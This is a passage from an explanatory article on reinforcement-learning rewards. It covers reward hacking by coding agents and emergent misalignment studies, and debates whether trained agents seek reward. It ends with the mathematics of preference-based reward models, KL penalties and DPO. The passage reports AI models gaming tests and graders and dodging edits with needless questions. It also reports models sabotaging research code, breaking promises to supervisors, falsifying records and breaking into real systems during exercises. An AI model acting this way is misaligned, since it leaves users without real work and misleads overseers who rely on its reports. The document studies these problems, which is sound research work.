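Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could be penalised for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognise as a hack than a broken call, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. The Tab model's reward favours acting once the chance of acceptance passes 25%, but Composer's reward had no such threshold because of a quirk that Jackson and colleagues do not explain. The share of replies containing edits fell steeply. The developers noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilise the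 rate of editing.

Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by writing good code, breaking a tool call or asking an unnecessary question, and writing good code was often the hardest. So before adding a penalty, designers need to check what reward the agent would get for failing in some other way, doing nothing, and producing data that the training program discards.

### Whether real users make hacks easier to catch

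Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that it also makes hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. In a live product, users trying to get work done will notice when it isn't done, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw that needs fixing.

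Real users have an advantage over simulated ones, whose reactions can be unrealistic. Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and both measures probably resemble the reactions Composer was trained on, so the results are weak evidence that the reward captures what users want.

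Composer's own history is a stronger objection. Broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but this could not affect training while the program was discarding those examples. The developers noticed the unnecessary questions through a change in the editing rate, which they happened to track. A complaint corrects the model only if it affects the reward or a developer sees it. Users also can't complain about faults they don't notice, and they may reward a flattering reply that is wrong.

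Simulations can also catch cheating if they include checks that do not affect the reward. SpecBench's hidden tests exposed the fake compiler without involving any users. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) similarly uses two evaluators during training. One has a known flaw and determines the reward, while a strict one checks the same programs only to inform the researchers. If the flawed evaluator accepts 80% of programs and the strict one accepts 50%, at least 30% of all programs were rewarded despite failing the strict check. Live training still reveals problems nobody thought to test for, but customers experience them first.

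### What rewarded hacks teach beyond the task

Training changes weights that a model uses for many tasks, so rewarding a hack on one task can change the model's behaviour on others. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this. The researchers taught a pretrained model about several hacks, either through invented documents added to its training text or through instructions in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be hacked in those ways. One hack was to make the test program exit with the code for success before any test could fail.

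The model learned to hack, as expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave more in tests, in ways that the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on the software for their own study, it tried to sabotage that software in 12% of cases. Further training on human preferences with ordinary chat prompts made its behaviour in chats acceptable, but the model continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

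Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented the hacking from spreading to other misbehaviour. The model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. Their explanation is that pretraining text links cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding a hack the model associates with cheating makes that other conduct more likely too. If the prompt permits the hack, the model is following instructions, and rewarding it has much less effect on its other behaviour.

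Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in supervised fine-tuning. They trained models on examples of bad behaviour and added explicit requests for it to the prompts, such as an instruction to hard-code test answers. In all four of their settings, the models learned less of the bad behaviour and about as much of the useful skill.

The Anthropic experiment shows that rewarded hacks can cause wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and taught the model the hacks beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that some training environments for using a computer had accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials. The model then showed related hacking in computer-use environments that it had not trained on. The hacking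 spread less widely than in the 2025 experiment, from one set of computer tasks to others. Anthropic checked every environment of this type and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a test set in which a model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle but can also rewrite the program that checks its answer. Researchers added a line about this loophole to the training prompts of two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The models used the loophole nearly every time during training, but almost never once the line was removed. The paper concludes that the habit depended on the prompt and had not become part of the models' general behaviour.

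However, the models could still hack nearly every time the line was present, so the training had tied the habit to a cue without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can hide misbehaviour behind such triggers. Tests could miss the misbehaviour if their prompts look nothing like the training prompts, and it could return when a user's request happens to resemble the training prompts.

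Not every kind of misbehaviour comes from a rewarded hack. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. In the most serious one, the model dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real. The investigators found similar biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards didn't directly encourage it. They could not identify a single root cause.

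### How often coding agents hack

Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely, mainly because some tests give models more opportunity to hack than others. Some tests set coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly, so any pass must be a hack. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Reward Hacking*, that model hacked 37.5% of such tasks, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% without that instruction and 37.5% with it. These rates are weak evidence of how often a model hacks in ordinary work, because they come from tasks where hacking is the only way to pass.

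*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found a much lower rate, 6.5%, on tasks that models could usually solve. Hacking was rare on tasks with one or two steps but much more common on tasks with five. The researchers then protected the grading code and restricted which files the models could reach, among other changes. The rate fell to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed stayed about the same, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. Closing loopholes in a training environment should also help, since a model cannot be rewarded for a hack that no longer works.

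Some loopholes come from how developers build training tasks. To make a coding task, they often copy a public software project and reset it to a date before someone fixed a bug. The agent has to fix the bug, and hidden tests determine its reward. If the copy includes the project's later history, the agent can look up the real fix and earn the same reward as if it had worked out the fix itself. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every model it tested tried to recover the answer in ways like this on hard problems, and argues that models learned to do so in training environments that exposed the answers.

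Cheating is even more common in security exercises. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three different prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Counting only honest solutions lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. A strict prompt that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

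Counting hacks is difficult because someone has to decide what each agent was doing. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by planting a known loophole in each of 89 command-line tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses it. The counts are reliable for the planted loopholes, but this method can't reveal hacks the researchers did not think of.

The newest models appear to cheat less. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But Anthropic says reward hacking in training gets harder to reduce as models advance, because more capable models can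 find loopholes that earlier ones missed.

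## Whether a trained agent wants reward

Whether a trained agent aims at reward is a separate question from whether it earns a lot of it. OpenAI's agent, which steered the boat in the lagoon, could have learned to hit targets without any part of its network representing the score. People often confuse this question with two broader claims, that a reward can express any goal and that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. Both claims could be true even if no trained agent aimed at reward.

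### Which goals a reward can express

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows when a reward can express a goal. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis claims that this is always possible. The paper describes a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles on those histories. A matching reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

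| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, at least one is as good as the other |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of a third outcome doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
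| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step |

The first four conditions come from the economic theory of utility. They guarantee that every history h has a utility u(h), and that the better of two gambles always has the higher expected utility. A designer could then set the reward for each step to the rise in utility it brings, but that rise might depend on everything that happened before. With the fifth condition, the reward depends only on the step t itself:

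u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the formula for the return, except that the discount factor can differ from step to step.

Some reasonable goals fail these conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips a day as possible, as long as each car averages no more than one speeding offence. Driving fast brings 30 trips and two offences, and driving carefully brings 20 trips and none. The company prefers careful driving, because fast driving breaks the limit. If each car also has a 50% chance of spending the day in the garage, fast driving averages 15 trips and one offence, and careful driving averages 10 trips and none. Both are now within the limit, so the company prefers fast driving. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options has reversed its preference. This violates independence, so no reward matches the goal. The company could instead subtract a fixed number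 of points per offence, but then enough extra trips would always outweigh another offence.

A strong dislike of risk can violate the fifth condition. Suppose a coin toss gives an agent 0 or 1, and the agent can then take another 0 or 1. If its designer values the average return but wants as little variation as possible, the agent should take 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. The best choice depends on an earlier reward, so the state has to include that reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that some tasks have no matching reward if the reward can depend only on the current state and action. It also gives efficient algorithms for finding such a reward when one exists.

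Completeness excludes goals whose parts nobody can rank against each other, and Bowling and colleagues give justice and mercy as a possible example. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. But all these results are about which goals a designer can write down as a reward, and an agent trained on a perfectly chosen reward could still end up pursuing a different goal.

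### Whether maximising reward is enough for intelligence

In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed the "reward is enough" hypothesis, that intelligence and all the abilities that go with it serve to maximise reward. If so, a sufficiently good reinforcement learning algorithm could produce general intelligence without a separate method for each ability, but only in an environment where maximising reward requires those abilities. The corridor robot doesn't need them, because it can maximise its reward with a table of three rows.

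*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to representing reward as a single number. Silver and colleagues had argued that a weighted sum can represent several objectives, and had treated methods with separate objectives as solutions for special cases. The taxi company is a counterexample to the claim about weighted sums, since no weighting of trips and offences reproduces its preferences. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximisation doesn't explain what researchers observe and is an unhelpful framework for studying intelligence. One reason to agree is that almost any behaviour maximises some reward, so the hypothesis rules out very little unless its defenders specify the reward in advance.

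The hypothesis also leaves open what goals an intelligent agent would have. Evolution produced human intelligence by selecting for reproduction, but people pursue food, love and mathematics, and often have fewer children as a result.

### Reward acts by changing the agent

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents will generally not come to value reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A corridor robot would be one if it preferred fooling the dock's sensor to charging its battery.

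Turner bases his argument on how training works. In the REINFORCE rule, the reward only scales the change to the policy's weights. The policy receives the number of the square and returns two probabilities, so it never needs to represent the reward. If the rewards stop after training, the robot still rolls right. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", and criticises textbooks, including Sutton and Barto's, for describing agents as trying to maximise reward.

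This premise is weakest for agents that plan. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to predict the result from the positions it reaches. A longer search reaches more finished games, where the true result replaces the prediction, so the network's errors matter less. Such programs became known for giving up pieces or territory when ahead to make victory safer, because their reward depended on winning, not on the margin. It is hard to deny that such a system aims at its reward when it searches enough, but with little search it mostly follows whatever its network has learned to associate with winning.

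The difference shows when the reward changes. Suppose someone moves the charging dock from square 5 to square 1 and updates the reward rule. A robot that plans its route with the rule turns left at once, but one that relies on stored Q-values keeps rolling right until new experience changes them.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't plan with a model of the environment. The essay still covers most training of language models, but these algorithms can train a model that plans. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and PPO doesn't prevent it from using some of them to work out how a grader will score the answer.

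### Updates build on what the model already does

Turner's second premise is that an update strengthens the computations the network was running when the agent earned the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements at the time, so training strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up", but not "do whatever gets the button pressed", because the robot has never followed that rule.

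Turner argues that the robot would have little reason to seize the button even after learning what it does. A robot that aims at tidy rooms could predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish. He includes Quintin Pope's qualification that the robot might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its aims. That would also be dangerous, but it would not be reward-seeking.

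In the original essay, Turner said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022 and now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

Language models are a harder case because their pretraining includes text about reinforcement learning. *Demand characteristics*, an essay on reward-seeking, argues that models start reinforcement learning with knowledge of reward models and safety tests, and can reason about what a task is measuring. If a model considers hidden tests in one attempt out of a hundred and passes more often when it does, those attempts have a positive advantage on average, and training makes the habit more common even if the model has no hostile goal. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed models with this kind of pretraining, so his second premise is much weaker for chatbots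 than for robots trained from scratch.

### Many aims earn the same reward

Suppose an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment. Training then doesn't favour an agent that aims at reward over one that aims at the goal or at red objects. Turner concludes that selecting for high reward doesn't by itself produce reward optimisers, just as selecting for reproduction didn't produce people who care only about reproducing.

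In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objects that these aims rarely earn exactly the same reward. Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of tasks. A model that always gives the correct answer would score 95%, while one that predicts the grader's verdict could score 100%. Over a long training run, updates should favour the second model. Lukas Finnveden adds in the same discussion that a model trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what the person will rate most highly.

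Steve Byrnes, another commenter, replies that a small advantage may come too late, because reward and task completion can coincide so often early in training that the agent learns to aim at completing tasks. A capable agent might then avoid the experiences that would change this aim. The theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy don't rule this out, because they apply only if the agent keeps trying every action, which Turner notes would soon destroy a robot in the real world.

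Turner shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce an agent that seeks reward, but he doesn't show that it rarely does. His critics show only that training can push agents in that direction. The strength of that push depends on how often the grader is wrong, how much the model knows about the grader, and how long training lasts.

Reward hacking doesn't settle whether a trained agent wants reward. A coding agent that stores the expected test results may aim only to pass the tests, not to get the numerical reward for passing. Even a statement such as "this will get a higher reward" is ambiguous. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its pretraining text, or treating reward as a means to something else.

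### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

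The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one the designers intended. In CoinRun the reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. But going right earned the same reward in every training level and was apparently easier to learn.

The share of coins collected can hide the problem, because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level and an agent can collect them without aiming at them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

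Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games:

- Agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape.
- In a game that rewarded opening chests, agents trained where keys were scarce went on collecting keys when they already had more than they could use.

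Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents whose coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins throughout it. But maximising average reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to find the coin wherever it is. If the coin is out of place in 1% of levels, an agent that misses all of those coins loses only 1% of its possible reward, so training may not correct the fault.

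*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises an agent's worst-case *regret*, the largest gap in any level between its return and the best possible one. It proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training nearly maximises average reward, but not when it nearly minimises worst-case regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always get that close to the minimum. Predicting which goal an agent will carry into a new setting is still an open problem, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies with toy agents that learn to pursue one object and then another.

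CoinRun supports the claim that many aims can earn the same reward in training. It is weaker evidence against reward-seeking, because an agent that sought reward and had learned to expect it at the right-hand end would also have run past the coin. To tell whether an agent seeks reward or just the right-hand end, researchers would have to change where it expects reward without changing anything else. That is hard with a game-playing network but easier with a language model, which can learn new facts from text.

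### What models write about their graders

The simplest evidence about language models comes from their written reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of its reasoning model o3 at several points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On tests of safe behaviour, the share of runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. It also reasoned more about grading and oversight, on both these tests and tests of ability. In one run it wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

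Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because on at least one test the model wrote about as much as before. The reasoning also predicted behaviour poorly. In a test where the model could give a safety board different answers from the ones it had submitted privately, it reasoned increasingly about oversight but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined the same stage of o3 wrote that people had dismissed it as merely seeking reward, when they should have concluded "we can't tell what it is".

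Safety training makes written reasoning even harder to interpret. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about graders fell from 54.9% of runs before safety training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write about graders.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

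*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's actions depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output.

The obvious way to test whether a trained agent wants reward is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and this sometimes works. In one run, a user asked for an odd number while a block of data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 answered 4. In tests of such conflicts, two versions of o3 ended with actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. But models often recognise the set-up, and one chose the user's preference because it reasoned that the real graders would reward that.

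The researchers therefore taught models false facts by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it. At first the researchers changed one belief at a time, which gave misleading results. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain way of writing loops, concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted that style.

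To prevent this, the researchers set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs written in style f, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(users prefer f)

where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)]. The logit makes changes near 0% and 100% comparable with changes in the middle. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used three choices of coding style that hardly matter in themselves, such as single or double quotation marks. They also replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

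The researchers first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks, but on the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for deciding which party a single model favours.

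They then applied it to four versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, again before safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. Gaps between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everything it read.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped these two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

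| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version's 87% rate was close to its rate before it read any documents, so it may already have been acting as though finishing the task was what counted. A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

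The measure also rose in models that had learned to hack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where both learned to edit the test files. On one style choice, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

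This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model act on what it believes a grader rewards, even against its developer's wishes. But the evidence comes from a single training run of o3, mostly on short tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. The definition is also broader than Turner's. A model that cares about reward itself would get the same result as one that pleases graders to avoid being retrained. When the prompt stated the conflict openly, o3 acted for the grader in less than half of the runs, which falls short of the reliable preference Turner requires.

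Researchers have also looked for signs of reward-seeking inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding from monitoring Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity. The monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In a later model, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with graders. According to that model's system card, quoted by a reader of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, this lowered the model's reward but mainly affected its style and presentation, with no large increase in misbehaviour.

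### Learning from reward and valuing it

Some of the disagreement comes from assuming that reward both drives learning and is what the agent values. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that in people, what drives learning is different from what they value. If reward is an innate signal, such as the response to sweet food, it is simple enough to drive learning. But then science and love would matter only as ways of triggering the signal, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead the achievement of goals such as proving a theorem, it is closer to what people value. But people have to learn such goals, so something else must already guide that learning.

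De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a separate quantity he calls *basic value*. He compares them to signals from the retina, which the brain uses to estimate an object's distance but which are not the distance itself. A person who understands this would treat an artificially produced reward like an optical illusion. Other evidence can also change the estimate of basic value. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even without tasting it.

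Human behaviour only partly fits this view. Turner himself thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure. A policy gradient also doesn't require an agent to estimate basic value, so a trained model might not treat a faked reward as an illusion.

An agent that learns the way de Font-Reaulx describes still depends on the quality of its signal. Under the usual assumptions for a table of values, its estimates converge to the right ones if the signal is correct on average. But if what matters is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, more experience doesn't correct the error.

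## How human preferences become a reward

The reward signal in chatbot training often starts with a person reading two replies to the same prompt and picking the better one. Developers convert these choices into scores, train a reward model to predict the scores of new replies, and limit how far the chatbot can change as they train it to score higher.

### From choices to scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this method to simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on its predictions as if they were ordinary rewards. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to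 write by hand.

To get from choices to numbers, the researchers used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Applied to chatbots, it assumes that every reply has a positive strength s, and that the odds of a rater picking reply B over reply A are s_B to s_A. Odds then multiply along a chain. If B beats A by 3 to 1 and C beats B by 3 to 1, C should beat A by 9 to 1. Taking the logarithm of each strength, r = ln s, turns the multiplication into addition, and r can serve as the reward:

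P(B preferred to A) = s_B/(s_A + s_B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)) = σ(r_B − r_A)

The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the *logistic function*, which turns any number into a probability. If three raters in four prefer reply B, the odds are 3 to 1, so B's reward exceeds A's by ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% majority corresponds to a gap of 2.20, and a 55% majority to a gap of 0.20. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

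The model simplifies how people choose. Because it gives each reply a single score, it can't represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't exactly match unanimous ratings with finite scores, because a probability of 100% requires an infinite gap between them. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability below 95%.

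### Training a reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same formula to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors worked on the data, and for each prompt a contractor ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, so it yields many comparisons for the effort of reading nine texts. The reward model was itself a language model, modified to produce a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Training adjusted its weights to reduce

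loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If both replies have the same score, the loss is 0.69. A gap of 1.10 in the right direction lowers it to 0.29, and the same gap in the wrong direction raises it to 1.39. If three raters choose B and one chooses A, the average loss is 0.56 when B scores 1.10 higher than A. Doubling that gap raises the average to 0.66, because the loss falls slightly for the three raters who chose B but rises much more for the one who chose A. The average is lowest when the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, so the reward model learns the size of the majority as well as its direction.

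A reward model is useful only if it can predict choices it has not seen. Ouyang and colleagues tested theirs on contractors whose choices were not in its training data, and it predicted 69.6% of those choices correctly. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model was nearly as accurate as another person would have been. People preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

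### Comparisons fix no zero point

Adding 5 to the rewards of both replies leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choices. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. The recorded preference is the same whether a rater finds both replies dangerous and picks the less dangerous one, or finds both excellent and picks the better one.

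Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the unknown constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a recipe that scores 2 isn't necessarily a better reply than a poem that scores 1. Developers usually set the zero point by hand. InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that the replies their contractors wrote averaged 0.

The choice rarely affects training, because the algorithm subtracts a baseline. But the missing information matters because, if every reply to a prompt is bad, the least bad one still has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. A model also can't learn from such a reward when to stay silent, as Cursor's Tab model does, unless raters also compared replies with no reply.

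### Thumbs ratings and silence

A thumbs rating is an absolute label, because it judges one reply without reference to another. Developers can use these labels to train a *classifier*, a model that estimates the probability of a thumbs-up from the prompt and the reply:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(score)

A reply with 75% approval has a score of ln 3, or 1.10. This is the same number as before, but it now measures the odds of a thumbs-up against a thumbs-down instead of the odds of one reply beating another. Adding 5 to the score would raise the predicted approval to 99.8%, which would not match the ratings. A score of zero therefore always means 50% approval, and two bad replies can both score below zero.

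Part of this advantage disappears in training. Suppose the classifier predicts 10% approval for three replies and 20% for a fourth. GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, makes the fourth reply more likely, even though the classifier predicts that 80% of raters would reject it. The absolute approval level helps only if the model has an alternative with a fixed value, such as showing nothing. A more dependable benefit of thumbs ratings is that a company can collect them in a normal chat, without asking the user to read two replies.

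Most users, however, press neither button. Suppose a chatbot writes 4,000 replies and receives three thumbs up and one thumbs down. Its approval rate is 75%, but that figure is based on only 0.1% of the replies. Four votes would give a very rough estimate even if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to vote, and there is usually no reason to think they are.

| Who is more likely to vote | Share of all users satisfied |
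|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users, by ten times | 97% |
| Neither | 75% |
| Satisfied users, by ten times | 23% |

The same four votes are consistent with all three rows. Counting missing votes as approval would give an approval rate above 99.9%, while counting them as disapproval would give a rate below 0.1%. Collecting more votes this way would make the 75% more precise but wouldn't help the company tell which row is right. To find out, it would need other evidence, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

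### The cost of leaving the starting model

A reward model has learned from a limited range of replies, and a policy that strays far from them can find text that scores well for no good reason. Developers therefore add a *KL penalty*, short for Kullback-Leibler, which charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the starting model. For each reply y, training uses

r(y) − β × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

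where π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, and β (beta) sets the size of the charge. At β = 1, a reply that has become twice as likely as it was at the start costs 0.69. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it a policy may settle on a single high-scoring answer.

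The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula. Suppose a designer moves a tiny amount of probability to reply y. For each unit moved, the expected reward rises by r(y), and the penalty rises by β × (ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1). When the policy is as good as it can be, moving probability from one reply to another can't bring any gain. The difference r(y) − β × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] must therefore be the same for every reply to the prompt. Solving for π(y) gives

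π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives two replies probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 1, the first reply has a weight of 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.2 × e¹ = 0.54. The weights sum to 1.34, so the second reply's probability rises to 0.54/1.34, or about 0.40. At β = 0.5, the second reply's weight is 0.2 × e² = 1.48, and its probability rises to 0.65. At β = 0.1, its probability exceeds 0.999. Always giving the second reply would earn the full reward of 1, but at β = 1 the penalty would be ln 5, or 1.61, so the reward minus the penalty would be lower than if the model were left unchanged.

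Adding a constant to every reward still doesn't change the result, because the factor it introduces also multiplies Z and cancels out. Unlike in training without the penalty, multiplying every reward by a positive number does change the result. For example, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

The size of β also affects how strongly the trained model favors the reply that most raters prefer. Suppose 55% of raters prefer reply B to reply A, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. After training, the probability that it gives B is 55% at β = 1, the same as the share of raters who prefer B, and 88% at β = 0.1. If 75% of raters prefer B, the probability at β = 0.1 is above 99.99%, so the model almost never gives A, even though a quarter of raters prefer it.

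The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. At β = 0.1, a reply that starts with a probability of one in a million would reach 50% under the formula if its reward were only 1.4 higher than that of every other reply. But the model would almost never write that reply during training.

### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to remove the reward model altogether. Solved for the reward, it becomes

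r(y) = β × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β × ln Z

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward. A program could calculate that reward from the policy's probabilities if it knew Z, but Z is a sum over every possible reply, and there are far too many to add up. The Bradley-Terry model sets no zero point for rewards, which is a drawback elsewhere but makes this method possible. The model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels.

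*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) inserts this difference into the loss for the reward model. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l,

loss = −ln σ(β × ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β × ln[π(l)/π₀(l)])

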